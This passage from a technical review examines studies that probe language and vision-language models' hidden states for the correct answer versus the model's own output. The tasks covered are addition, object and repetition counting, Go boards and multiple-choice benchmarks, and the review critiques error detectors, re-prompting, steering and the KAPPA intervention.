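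Two other results support Sun and colleagues. Their plain regression could have added two linearly stored numbers, but it failed at every layer, even though the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum is close to a linear function of the sum. Zhu and colleagues replaced hidden states in Mistral-7B during four-digit additions to see which ones affected the answer. The states at the input numbers affected it up to about layer 14, and the state at the end of the prompt affected it after layer 20. The result therefore seems to reach the position before the answer only in later layers, about where Sun and colleagues' probes begin to succeed.

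They conclude that the probes most likely refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model's output step doesn't fully decode. They explicitly do not claim that the probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer.

Wen and colleagues' work suggests that the noisy part may be the model's estimate of the sum of the lower digits, which determines the carry. In 356 + 243, the hundreds digits add to 5 and the lower digits add to 99, just short of a carry. Measured in hundreds, the lower sum is 0.99, and the carry is its whole-number part, zero. A model that estimates this sum as 1.01 will carry one and write 6 instead of 5. In Qwen3-4B, errors clustered where the sum, measured this way, was close to a whole number, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 accounted for most of the pattern. At the digit they studied most closely, 93% of the errors were off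 by one.

They also rebuilt each digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry, which gave 86.7% accuracy. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it to only 90.5%. The column sum is therefore mostly intact in the hidden state, and the carry is the weak part. A ground-truth probe could do well on such a state by weighing the two better than the model does. The probe would then be finishing the addition, which is somewhere between finding the answer and calculating it from scratch.

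*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines questions in which a model has to recall two numbers and add them. When DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 answered incorrectly, both numbers were easier to read than on correct trials, but the sum was nearly absent, appearing 10 to 16 times less often. The test checks for the sum among the highest-ranked number tokens and does not train a probe, so it may miss information a probe would find. Wen and colleagues found such a gap in Qwen3-4B, where trained probes could read the digit from about layer 24, but applying the model's unembedding directly showed little until layer 30.

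### Detecting errors

If one probe predicts the true digit and another predicts the digit the model is about to output, a disagreement between them should signal an error. Sun and colleagues built three detectors on this rule, using pairs of circular, logistic and MLP probes. For a fourth, they trained two circular probes jointly and converted the difference between their angles into a probability that the answer is correct. They trained this detector only on right-or-wrong labels, so its angles need not match the two digits. The fifth is a single MLP trained directly to classify the answer as right or wrong.

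All five were near chance in early layers. In later layers, most exceeded 90% accuracy and the best reached 95.4%, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict. Removing the solved examples from the prompt made little difference (94.6%).

The 50% baseline is low because some sums are harder than others. A detector could beat it by learning that sums like 356 + 243 tend to go wrong, without comparing any answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a model's written solution will be correct and includes the difficulty of the question in the baseline. Compared with that baseline, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions, although they still helped to separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question. Sun and colleagues have only one answer per sum, so they can't test whether their detector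 separates right from wrong answers to the same sum.

The balanced test set also makes the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, and the model gets its usual 1.04% of sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, the detector would flag 99 of the 104 errors and about 495 of the 9,896 correct answers, so only one flag in six would point to a real mistake.

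### Word problems

To test the probes in a more realistic setting, Sun and colleagues used the addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They used another language model to turn the problems into templates, filled in new numbers between 100 and 999, and had Gemma write out its reasoning as a chain of equations. Gemma solved only 29.6% of the problems, partly because 17% of its steps broke the required format. Of the steps that followed the format, 94.1% were correct. The researchers took one step from each response, for a total of 685, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong steps.

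| Setting | Output probe | Ground-truth probe | Lowest possible accuracy on errors | Error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit sums | about 92% | over 90% | 80% | up to about 95% |
| Equations in word problems | about 92% | 80–90% | 60–80% | 80–90% |
| Free-form reasoning | 87% | 69% | 38% | 72% |

The fourth column shows the result of the calculation above for the ground-truth probe, assuming that half the examples are errors. The other columns show the best probe of each type.

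Detectors trained on plain sums reached about 85% on the word-problem equations with no further training, nearly matching detectors trained on those equations. The transferred detectors are the better evidence because, having been trained on isolated sums, they could not have learned that later equations are more often wrong. Detectors trained on the word-problem equations could have learned this, since the researchers took the first equation from each response with no mistakes and the first wrong equation, which could come later, from every other response.

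The free-form test removed the equation format and let the model reason in ordinary sentences. The probes came from sums of numbers with three to five digits. The output probe stayed fairly accurate, but the ground-truth probe's accuracy fell to 69%, which means it might recover the true digit on as few as 38% of the errors. The plain regression scored below 5% for both digits, worse than guessing.

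### Asking the model to try again

Sun and colleagues then used a detector, the single MLP at layer 25 trained on plain sums, to decide when the model should redo a step. They ran it on the 685 equations. Whenever it flagged a step, they added a short message telling the model that the step looked suspicious and should be done again, followed by the same equation up to the equals sign.

The detector flagged 200 steps, 178 of them wrong and 22 right. The two most effective of five messages corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and made none of the 22 correct answers wrong. A sterner message, which stated that the step was definitely wrong, corrected 16 errors and made one correct answer wrong. However, 22 cases are too few to rule out a harm rate of around 10%. If about half of the 685 steps were wrong, the detector missed nearly half of the errors, and the procedure corrected only about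 6% of all errors.

The model repeated many mistakes even though its hidden states apparently contained something close to the right answer. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. It finds that language models compute sums and check them through structurally separate processes, and suggests that this is why smaller models struggle to notice even simple arithmetic errors.

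Wen and colleagues also tested re-prompting on their longer sums, interrupting the model at the doubtful digit, but it worked less well. It corrected 0.08% of the errors in Qwen3-4B, 8% in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Gemma 3 4B, and the share of correct digits fell from 86% to 80%, 93% to 88% and 73% to 71%, respectively. They suspect that the hidden states from the first attempt continue to influence the second. Replacing the model's digit with the ground-truth probe's reading instead of re-prompting raised the share of correct digits to 89%, 95% and 85%.

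## Counting objects in images

The prompts in the addition experiments contained both numbers to add, but a model counting seven cups in a picture has to work out the count from the image. El-Shangiti and colleagues applied Sun and colleagues' design for addition to counting objects in images. They trained one probe to predict the true count, one to predict the model's count, and one to predict whether the model's count is wrong.

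A vision-language model has two main parts, a vision encoder and a text decoder. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector. The decoder, an ordinary language model, receives these vectors together with the question and writes the answer. A miscount can start in the encoder, if it doesn't represent the objects separately, or in the decoder, if it fails to add them up or to write the number that matches the total.

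### Three probes on four models

The four models were the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2 and the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. El-Shangiti and colleagues generated pictures of one to nine circles, squares or triangles in ten colours. They made four sets, based on whether the objects in a picture shared a colour and whether they shared a shape. A fifth set, of non-synthetic images, came from an existing benchmark, CountBench. The models' accuracy ranged from 24%, for InternVL2-1B on objects of one colour and one shape, to 92%, for Qwen3-VL-8B on objects of one shape in several colours.

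A ground-truth probe could reach these figures by predicting the model's own answers, so high accuracy is much more informative for InternVL2-1B than for Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper scores its probes by F1, which combines the share of a label's cases that the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct.

In the text decoder, the probes read the last token of the prompt. In the vision encoder, El-Shangiti and colleagues tried both the last image token and the average over all patches. The average worked better on all four synthetic sets, and they suggest this is because the information needed for counting is spread across the whole image.

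In their discussion of the vision encoder, El-Shangiti and colleagues report that MLP probes for the true count often peaked by the fifth or tenth layer and then stayed level, although in the Qwen3-VL models they declined after the middle layers. Probes for the model's own output usually peaked only in the final layers and generally scored lower. They conclude that the model represents the correct answer long before the layers that determine its output.

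An early peak in the encoder is weaker evidence than that. If the shapes are similar in size, the area they cover grows with their number, so the average patch vector contains a rough measure of the count even if the model hasn't computed one. An MLP can turn this measure into a number by itself. The output probe is also hard to interpret here, because the encoder finishes before the decoder processes the question. The probe can't find an answer in the encoder, and can only learn which answers this model tends to give for which pictures.

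The error detector can use a shortcut too. El-Shangiti and colleagues point out that the models make more mistakes on crowded pictures, so a detector in the encoder can score well by measuring how crowded the picture is. A detector in the text decoder could use the same shortcut. If a model were always right up to three objects and always wrong above three, a detector that reads only the true count would be perfect, without any information about the model's answer. Comparing right and wrong answers to pictures with the same true count would remove this shortcut.

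Hidden states also predict errors on questions that don't involve counting. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Linear probes for correctness reached an AUROC above 0.95 in two of three model families. These probes can't be using a count as a shortcut, but they could be using some other sign that a picture is difficult.

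### What the SVCCA scores compare

El-Shangiti and colleagues base the word "misaligned" in their title on SVCCA, which here is the mean cosine between the strongest directions of the two probes' weights. They interpret a score near 1 to mean that the ground-truth probe and the output probe read the same subspace, and a score near 0 to mean that the subspaces are almost perpendicular.

The scores depended heavily on the type of probe. On CountBench, across four models and three random seeds, pairs of MLP probes and pairs of circular probes were nearly orthogonal, while pairs of linear probes were much more closely aligned. Scores tended to be lower when the two probes' best layers were far apart. They could also be low when the layers were close together, so El-Shangiti and colleagues argue that depth alone doesn't explain the divergence. They interpret the results to mean that the probes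 occupy a partly shared subspace but read it along misaligned directions.

The difference between probe types is a problem for this reading. All the probes of one model learn from the same pictures and labels, and the choice of probe does not affect how the model treats its two counts. If the score is near zero for one type and much higher for another, part of it must reflect the probe. The first layer of an MLP probe acts directly on the hidden state, but it has one row per hidden unit rather than one per count, and these rows start as random numbers. Two MLPs trained on identical labels could therefore end with nearly perpendicular weights if they started from different random numbers.

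The score expected by chance is a lower reference point. Two random subspaces with eight directions each have a mean cosine of about 0.04 in a hidden state with 4,096 entries and about 0.08 in one with 1,000. A score of 0.15 would therefore be two to four times the chance level, even though it looks close to zero.

The upper reference point is the cosine between two probes for the same label, which can be far below 1. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten logistic regressions, each on a different set of 500 examples, to detect toxic replies from one layer of Gemma 3 1B. The mean cosine between these probes was 0.25, an angle of 75.5°.

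The figure of 0.25 doesn't transfer directly to counting, which needs several directions where toxicity needs only one. El-Shangiti and colleagues' two probes can also learn from the same pictures, which should make their noise more similar and raise the ceiling. Even so, noise in the probes could account for part of the near-zero scores.

The higher scores of the linear probes are also ambiguous. The models answered between 40% and 80% of the CountBench questions correctly, and for those questions the correct count and the model's own count are the same label. This overlap alone can raise the score. The SVCCA results are compatible with separate directions for the correct count and the model's own count, but they would look much the same if the model had only one count and the probes were noisy.

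### Steering towards the true count

In a steering experiment on InternVL2-1B, El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether the ground-truth probe's direction affects the answer. They multiplied the direction by a strength α, added it to the hidden state, and repeated the experiment with a random direction as a control.

On pictures with several colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to nearly 46% at a moderate strength. On the two sets with a single shape, it rose by six to eight points. The random direction left accuracy near its starting level when α was small and lowered it as α grew. Pushing too far along the probe's direction also reduced accuracy, which fell below its starting level at an α of about 45 on pictures with one colour and several shapes. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the probe's direction is a good local approximation, and that a large push takes the hidden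 state outside the region where it holds.

This is the paper's best evidence that the decoder responds to what the ground-truth probe finds. It also suggests that the near-orthogonal SVCCA scores shouldn't be taken too literally. If the true count lay along directions that later layers ignored, adding more of it would have no effect.

A random direction, however, is a fairly easy control to beat. Any push towards larger numbers would help a model that undercounts, even if the push didn't encode the right count for the image. The output probe's direction would be a more demanding control, because if it raised accuracy just as much, the ground-truth direction would have no special role.

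### Asking the model to count again

El-Shangiti and colleagues also used their error detectors to decide when a model should count again. When a detector's estimated probability of an error was 0.5 or more, they showed the model its first answer, told it the answer was definitely wrong and asked for the correct count. They compared this with re-prompting on every picture and on the same number of pictures chosen at random. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on pictures with several colours and shapes.

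| Model | First answer | Re-prompt on all | Same number at random | Re-prompt when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.5 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 83.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is for InternVL2-4B. Telling that model it was wrong after every picture gave a slightly larger gain, so the detector saved computation but added no accuracy. Re-prompting on every picture did at least as well as the detector in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and image set. The detector was much more useful for InternVL2-1B, because re-prompting that model on every picture lowered its accuracy. The detector also beat a simpler rule based on the uncertainty of the model's output, which lowered InternVL2-1B's accuracy on two of the four synthetic sets. The gain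 for Qwen3-VL-2B is about one more correct answer in a test set of 234 pictures, a size inferred from the published percentages.

Telling InternVL2-1B about an error mostly didn't help it find the right count, as it might have if the model had that count available. On the pictures in the table, it corrected 8% to 10% of the errors that the detectors flagged, while a random choice among the eight counts other than its first answer would have corrected 12.5%. It improved because the answers it replaced were nearly all wrong, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model used a stored count. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 31% on the same set and up to 61% on another. These rates are well above chance, but a model that is usually off by one could reach them by trying a neighbouring number.

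### Repeated actions in video

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, put the probe at the last place where a count could be represented before the model turns it into a number. They asked video models how many times an action repeats, with counts from 1 to 20. Of their 42,233 clips, 32,233 came from exercise videos, each cut to contain a whole number of repetitions. The other 10,000 were synthetic four-second clips in which one thing changed periodically, such as a flashing disc or a bar sweeping across a square.

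Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested seven general-purpose models, and all did badly at high counts. On exercise clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best model came within one of the true count 22% of the time, compared with 66% for a specialist counting model. They then trained a linear ground-truth probe on 1,000 clips for the two strongest models, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe read the final layer at the last token of the prompt, the state that the unembedding multiplies to choose the first token of the answer. They didn't train an output probe because they could compare the ground-truth probe directly with the model's answer.

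The table shows how often the answer and the probe came within one of the true count, in per cent.

| Clips and model | 1–6 repetitions: answer, probe | 7–13: answer, probe | 14–20: answer, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, Cosmos-Reason2 | 56.0, 68.0 | 40.7, 39.7 | 19.4, 45.6 |
| Exercise, Qwen3-VL | 58.9, 58.9 | 14.0, 37.9 | 4.7, 39.4 |
| Synthetic, Cosmos-Reason2 | 53.8, 92.3 | 0.0, 90.7 | 0.0, 91.3 |
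| Synthetic, Qwen3-VL | 58.4, 93.9 | 0.0, 90.5 | 0.0, 93.5 |

On the exercise clips, Qwen3-VL's answers missed by 7.88 repetitions on average and its probe by 3.05. Answering "ten" every time would miss by only 5.0. The probe learns from its training labels that counts run from 1 to 20, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the hidden state. For Cosmos-Reason2, however, the model's answers missed by 3.91 and the probe by 2.49. A probe trained on shuffled labels missed by 6.57, so the real probe does get information from the hidden state.

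That information could have been the length of the clip, since more repetitions take longer. Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested this on Cosmos-Reason2. After they statistically removed the effect of duration, the probe's readings still correlated with the true count at 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers. A constant bias or a wrong scale doesn't affect correlation, so this comparison also largely removes the probe's advantage from being trained on the range of counts.

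The synthetic clips all last four seconds, so the probes can't use clip length to estimate the count, but at high counts they can't be following individual repetitions either. Qwen3-VL received 16 frames per clip, as did Cosmos-Reason2, which took four frames per second. Showing one flash takes at least one frame with the disc and one without it, so 16 frames can show at most eight flashes. The probes nevertheless came within one on more than 90% of clips with 14 to 20 repetitions. More likely, sampling a fast cycle at regular intervals leaves a characteristic pattern, as when a wheel on film seems to turn slowly, and the probes learned which pattern goes with which count.

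The frames are sufficient for one to six repetitions, and in that range the difference between the probes' 92% to 94% and the models' 54% to 58% is real. But because the duration is fixed, the count is proportional to the speed of the change. The probe could be detecting that speed, which a model might register without counting the repetitions.

The results by layer raise a similar doubt. Cosmos-Reason2's probe missed by 2.91 repetitions after the first block of the decoder, 2.51 after a middle block and 2.49 after the last. Most of the information the probe could use was therefore present before the decoder had done much processing. The error of Qwen3-VL's probe fell more with depth, from 4.09 to 2.97, and then stayed about level at 3.05.

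The models' wrong answers clustered on a few numbers. Ten made up 13.7% of the answers and twelve 7.6%, where an even spread over 20 counts would give 5% each. Two-digit numbers take several tokens, which could distort a comparison of first-token scores. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore also compared the scores of the single-token words "one" to "twenty". The top-scoring word was then "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2, whatever the true count. However, the prompt had asked for an integer, so number words may have been unlikely outputs anyway.

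Khoshnoodi and Bargal suggest that numbers are given as answers more often when their words are more common in ordinary text. The correlation over 20 numbers was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation, and it could be a coincidence.

### Stones on a Go board

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small model from scratch to control which numbers it saw. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones on a Go board, with white stones as distractors. It was always right within those limits. Its accuracy dropped to zero beyond 49 stones, although it could still count 75 characters in a text.

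They split each error into a vision part and a language part. A linear probe looks at the vector for every patch of the board and decides whether there is a black stone on it. Adding up its decisions gives what they call the hidden number, N_H. With N_G for the true number and N_P for the model's answer, the two parts are

vision gap = |N_H − N_G|

language gap = |N_H − N_P|

If a board has 75 stones, and the probe finds 75 while the model answers 49, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26. Pang and colleagues trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones, but the vision gap stayed practically zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap rose sharply from 50 stones onward. When the model was wrong, it mostly answered 49, a small number such as 5 or 6, or nothing.

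They repeated the test on Qwen3-VL-32B, with 6×6 boards and up to 20 stones. The model's accuracy began to fall after about five stones and approached zero by 15. The vision gap averaged less than 0.1. Probes were over 99% accurate on the first 40 layers of the decoder and slightly less accurate on the last 20 or so.

These probes show that the model registers every stone, but not that it encodes the total, because the researchers do the adding outside the model. The small model's layer-by-layer probes have the same limitation. Pang and colleagues trained them on up to 49 stones and tested them on 50 to 99, and a classifier with one label per total could not output a total missing from its training data. The 100% accuracy they report must therefore refer to single stones, although they interpret it as showing that the last layer encodes the exact total.

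A separate experiment gives better evidence of a total. Pang and colleagues trained the small model to say whether a picture and a text contained the same number of items, again with at most 49 stones. On 50 to 99 stones, its accuracy stayed above 70% (guessing would give 50%) but began to decline around the middle of that range. To succeed, the model has to compare a quantity from the picture with one from the text, even though it can't name the quantity in the picture. A rough estimate may be enough if the unequal pairs differ by a lot.

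They also tested whether the small model uses the stones that the probe finds. When they hid one to three of these stones from the model's attention, its answer dropped by exactly that number in nearly every case. When they hid five, it did so in about three quarters of cases. This is direct evidence that the model uses these stones, but it comes from boards with up to 49 stones, on which the model counts correctly.

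Pang and colleagues' explanation is that the model has separate representations of quantity for pictures and for text, connected only by the pairs it saw in training. As evidence, they report that in 73.6% of cases, the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) needed for counting stones did not overlap with those needed for counting characters. But the decoder has only four heads, two in each of two layers. If each task needed one head, chosen independently at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time, so the overlap figure may not be evidence of separate representations.

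### Whether the failure is in the same place

All three studies conclude that the models encode the objects or actions well enough and that the errors arise later. But their probes decode different things, so the studies support this conclusion in different ways.

| Study | Position of the probe | What the probe recovers | Where the researchers place the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | last prompt token, best layer for each probe | the total | the true count and the model's count lie along different directions |
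| Khoshnoodi and Bargal | last prompt token, final layer | the total | turning the final hidden state into an answer |
| Pang and colleagues | every image patch | single stones, which the researchers add up | linking a visual quantity to a number |

Pang and colleagues' results leave open whether the model fails to add the stones or fails to name the sum. The other two studies find the total itself at the position just before the answer. If their probes read a count that the model has computed, this would favour a failure to name the sum. The objections about covered area, speed and sampling patterns all concern whether the probes read such a count.

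Even if the total reaches the final hidden state, the unembedding is probably not the cause of the error. The same matrix produces the right number when a model counts characters in a text. It reads only what earlier layers have written along certain directions, so a count that lies along other directions points to a fault in those layers. In that case, Khoshnoodi and Bargal's result shows how far through the model the count persists, but the error could have occurred many layers earlier.

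The wrong answers also differ between the studies. Khoshnoodi and Bargal's models and the small Go model each repeatedly gave a few particular numbers, as one would expect if the visual count had no influence on the answer. Qwen3-VL-32B's errors on the Go boards were widely spread, with frequent overcounts and undercounts. Pang and colleagues describe this as approximate estimation, which would mean that some information about quantity affects the answer but is too imprecise to give the right number.

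## Multiple-choice questions

A model that adds or counts has to produce a number, but on a multiple-choice question it only has to pick one of the listed options. Each of the two probes therefore needs only three or four labels, one per option, whatever the question is about. Park and colleagues (ICML 2026) used this format to compare the probes on eleven sets of questions. If a linear ground-truth probe predicts the correct option accurately, they count the model as knowing the answer. This inference is weaker if something else could have made the probe accurate.

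### Eleven sets of questions

The two main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three of the benchmarks test reasoning: a four-option version of the GSM8K word problems and two groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), one algorithmic and one linguistic. Five test knowledge: three subject groups of MMLU exam questions, ARC-Challenge on school science, and PubMedQA on biomedical research. The last three are TruthfulQA and the age and religion parts of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias.

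The probes read the last token of the prompt, which ends with a phrase like "The correct answer is (", so the next token is the symbol of the chosen option. Language models often choose an option because of its position or symbol, and this bias would make the model disagree with the ground-truth probe for reasons unrelated to knowledge. To limit this, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats for each model and benchmark and kept the one that spread the model's answers most evenly. They also presented each question with its options in several orders, so that the correct answer appeared equally often in each position.

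They trained both probes at every layer. Among the layers where the output probe exceeded 85% on validation data, they chose the one where the ground-truth probe was most accurate. The table shows the results for four of the benchmarks, with the ground-truth probe's gain over the model in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Model's accuracy | Probe's gain | Agreement | Model's errors that the probe gets right |
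|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% | 45–66% |
| Llama, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% | 73–87% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% | 6–37% |
| Llama, MMLU-STEM | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% | 0–10% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% | 52–72% |
| Qwen, BBQ-Age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% | 55–75% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% | 5–40% |
| Qwen, MMLU-STEM | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% | 1–15% |

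The last column does not come from the paper, but it follows from the other three. Let a be the percentage of questions that only the probe gets right and b the percentage that only the model gets right. Then a − b is the gain, and a + b can't exceed the percentage on which the two disagree, so

gain ≤ a ≤ (gain + 100 − agreement) / 2

For Llama on TruthfulQA, a lies between 19.6 and 28.75. The model answers 43.3% of the questions wrong, so the probe gets between 45% and 66% of those right, compared with 33% for guessing among the other three options. BBQ-Age has three options, so guessing between the other two would get 50%, and the probe does better than that for both models. The probe therefore recovers correct answers that the model failed to give on these two benchmarks.

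Agreement is also low on GSM8K, and for Llama it is even lower than on TruthfulQA. But most of this disagreement could come from the probe and the model both doing poorly and choosing different options. The probe's accuracy is only 36.6%, where guessing gives 25%, and it may answer correctly on as few as 6% of the questions the model gets wrong.

On MMLU-STEM the probe mostly gives the same answer as the model, even when the model is wrong. Llama gets 45.3% of the questions wrong, and the probe's answer differs from Llama's on only 8.9% of the questions. Even if Llama were wrong on all of those, the probe would still repeat four fifths of its errors. Park and colleagues trained this probe on the correct answers to about 10,000 prompts, but the result is close to an output probe. Apparently the model's own choice was the best linear predictor of the correct answer at this position. Results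 on the other knowledge benchmarks were similar, with gains between −0.6 and +3.4 points.

### Angles that grow with the gap

Park and colleagues examined the geometry layer by layer on the three benchmarks they single out for large gaps: TruthfulQA, GSM8K and BBH-Algorithmic. In the early and middle layers, the mean principal angle between the two probe subspaces was about 60° to 80°. In the late layers, where they chose their probes, it rose to nearly 90°, about the same as for random subspaces. The CKA at those late layers was between 0.4 and 0.8, well above the random control of about 0.2.

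Their conference slides add a simpler comparison for Qwen, the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the first option. It was 0.61 to 0.68 on GSM8K and TruthfulQA and 0.97 to 0.99 on MMLU-STEM and ARC-Challenge. This correlation is the covariance-weighted cosine of the two probe directions. By this measure, the two probes are still fairly similar on the large-gap benchmarks, even though the angles between their directions are nearly 90°.

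They then asked whether benchmarks with larger angles also have larger gaps, with the gap defined as one minus the agreement rate. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama (p = 0.001). With eight benchmarks and no ties, this means the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. For Qwen the correlation was 0.619 (p = 0.106), which could easily be chance. Park and colleagues call the misalignment a systematic correlate of the gap in the paper, but in the slides they make the much stronger claim that it is the "structural driver" of the gap.

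The correlation can't support the stronger claim, because the angle and the gap are close to being two measurements of the same thing. The output probe predicts the model's answer on most questions, so the gap is roughly how often the two probes choose different options. The angle is how far apart their weights point. Two linear probes that read the same hidden states will naturally disagree more often if their weights differ more. In the simplest case, with yes-or-no probes that have no constant term and hidden states spread evenly in all directions, the relation is exact:

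disagreement = θ / 180°

Probes 60° apart disagree on a third of the examples, and probes 90° apart disagree on half. Geometry would then produce a rank correlation of 1 between angle and disagreement, whatever the probes had learned.

Overlapping labels also link the two quantities. Llama is right on 85% of ARC-Challenge, so the two probes share most of their training labels, which makes their weights and choices more similar. On MMLU-STEM the labels match much less often, but the ground-truth probe learned to predict the model's answers anyway, which had the same effect. A ground-truth probe that hardly works produces both a large angle and a large gap, because its weights are mostly noise. They are therefore nearly perpendicular to the other probe's weights, and the probe's choices often differ from the model's. Llama's probe on GSM8K may be an example.

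### How much of the angle is noise?

Part of the angle may be noise, and Park and colleagues don't report a baseline angle between two probes trained on the same label. The risk is high on TruthfulQA, which has 2,208 training prompts, while the hidden state has roughly 4,000 dimensions. With fewer prompts than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one.

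The number of different questions is even smaller. Park and colleagues tested on 10,552 GSM8K prompts, exactly eight times the 1,319 questions in the test set. If they also used eight orders for each TruthfulQA question, the 2,208 TruthfulQA prompts come from only 276 questions.

Another of their measurements gives a rough idea of the noise. They compared the output probe's subspace with the directions in the unembedding matrix that set the scores of option symbols such as A, B, C and D. At the late layers, the mean angle was 65° to 70°, a cosine of about 0.38. If the ground-truth probe were reading these same directions with equal but independent noise, the cosine between the two probes would be 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.15, an angle of 82°.

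The reported angles are closer to 90° than that, which favours Park and colleagues' view that the correct answer and the model's answer lie along different directions. But the estimate is crude. The correct answer is harder to predict than the model's own, so the ground-truth probe is probably noisier, and extra noise would also push the angle towards 90°.

### KAPPA: writing the probe's scores into the hidden state

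If a model has the correct answer but fails to use it, moving the answer to where the model will use it should improve accuracy. Park and colleagues designed an intervention to do this, called KAPPA (Knowledge-Aligned Prediction through Projection-based Adjustment). It makes the smallest change to the hidden state that causes the output probe to give the scores the ground-truth probe gave before the change.

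Let W_know and W_pred be the weights of the ground-truth and output probes, with one column for each option, and let b_know and b_pred be their constants. For a hidden state h, the probes' scores are

z_know = W_knowᵀh + b_know

z_pred = W_predᵀh + b_pred

KAPPA looks for the new hidden state h′ that minimises ‖h′ − h‖² subject to

W_predᵀh′ + b_pred = z_know

Write the change as δ = h′ − h. Subtracting the equation for z_pred turns the condition into W_predᵀδ = z_know − z_pred. Any part of δ at right angles to all the columns of W_pred would make δ longer without affecting the left side. The shortest δ is therefore a combination of those columns, δ = W_pred c, for some list of coefficients c. Putting this into the condition gives W_predᵀW_pred c = z_know − z_pred. If the columns are linearly independent, one can solve for c, and

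h′ = h + W_pred (W_predᵀW_pred)⁻¹ (z_know − z_pred)

A case with two dimensions and one direction per probe shows what happens. Let w_pred = (2, 0), w_know = (0, 1) and h = (1, −1), with no constants. The output probe's score is 2 × 1 = 2, which means yes, and the ground-truth probe's score is −1, which means no. The difference z_know − z_pred is −3, and w_predᵀw_pred is 4. The formula gives

h′ = (1, −1) + (2, 0) × (−3/4) = (−0.5, −1)

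The output probe now gives 2 × (−0.5) = −1, the same as the ground-truth probe. The second coordinate has not changed, because the push is only along w_pred.

In their experiments, Park and colleagues made this change much larger by replacing z_know in the formula with αz_know. They set α to 30 when they changed one layer and 10 when they changed three or six. In the example, an α of 30 sets the output probe's target to −30 and gives h′ = (−15, −1), so the hidden state moves by 16 instead of 1.5. An α of 10 moves it by 6. Only aligning the two sets of scores would mean α = 1, so with α at 10 or 30, KAPPA is closer to replacing the model's choice with the probe's.

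KAPPA's formula also matches the average score, which is unnecessary. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, so matching the average has no effect on which option the output probe predicts. It does add a push along the average of the output probe's columns, and α multiplies the target of that push too.

### What KAPPA changed

The table compares accuracy before and after the intervention. The fixed vector comes from contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method that adds the same vector to every hidden state. This vector is the average difference between prompts that end in the correct option and prompts that end in a wrong one.

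| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | Fixed vector | KAPPA, one layer | KAPPA, six layers | Ground-truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 84.3 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
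| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, GSM8K | 63.5 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 60.8 | 56.6 |

Llama's gains on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age are large, and the TruthfulQA gain held up when Park and colleagues resampled the wrong options with ten random seeds. Qwen 2.5 gained much less. Its probe outscored the model by 21.3 points on TruthfulQA, and six-layer KAPPA closed only 5.3 points of that gap. The comparison with the fixed vector is somewhat unfair, since Park and colleagues added that vector at a strength of 1 but amplified their own method.

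KAPPA's success shows that the output probe's subspace can control the model's answer. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the correct answer, because the same formula would push the model towards any scores substituted for z_know, right or wrong. The change in accuracy therefore depends on how good those scores are.

KAPPA can do harm when the ground-truth probe is less accurate than the model. On GSM8K, Qwen3 14B answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, while its ground-truth probe was right on only 56.6%. One-layer KAPPA raised the agreement between them from 63.5% to 73.8%, but the model's accuracy fell to 53.0%. By Park and colleagues' measure, the gap between knowing and answering shrank, even though the model's answers got worse.

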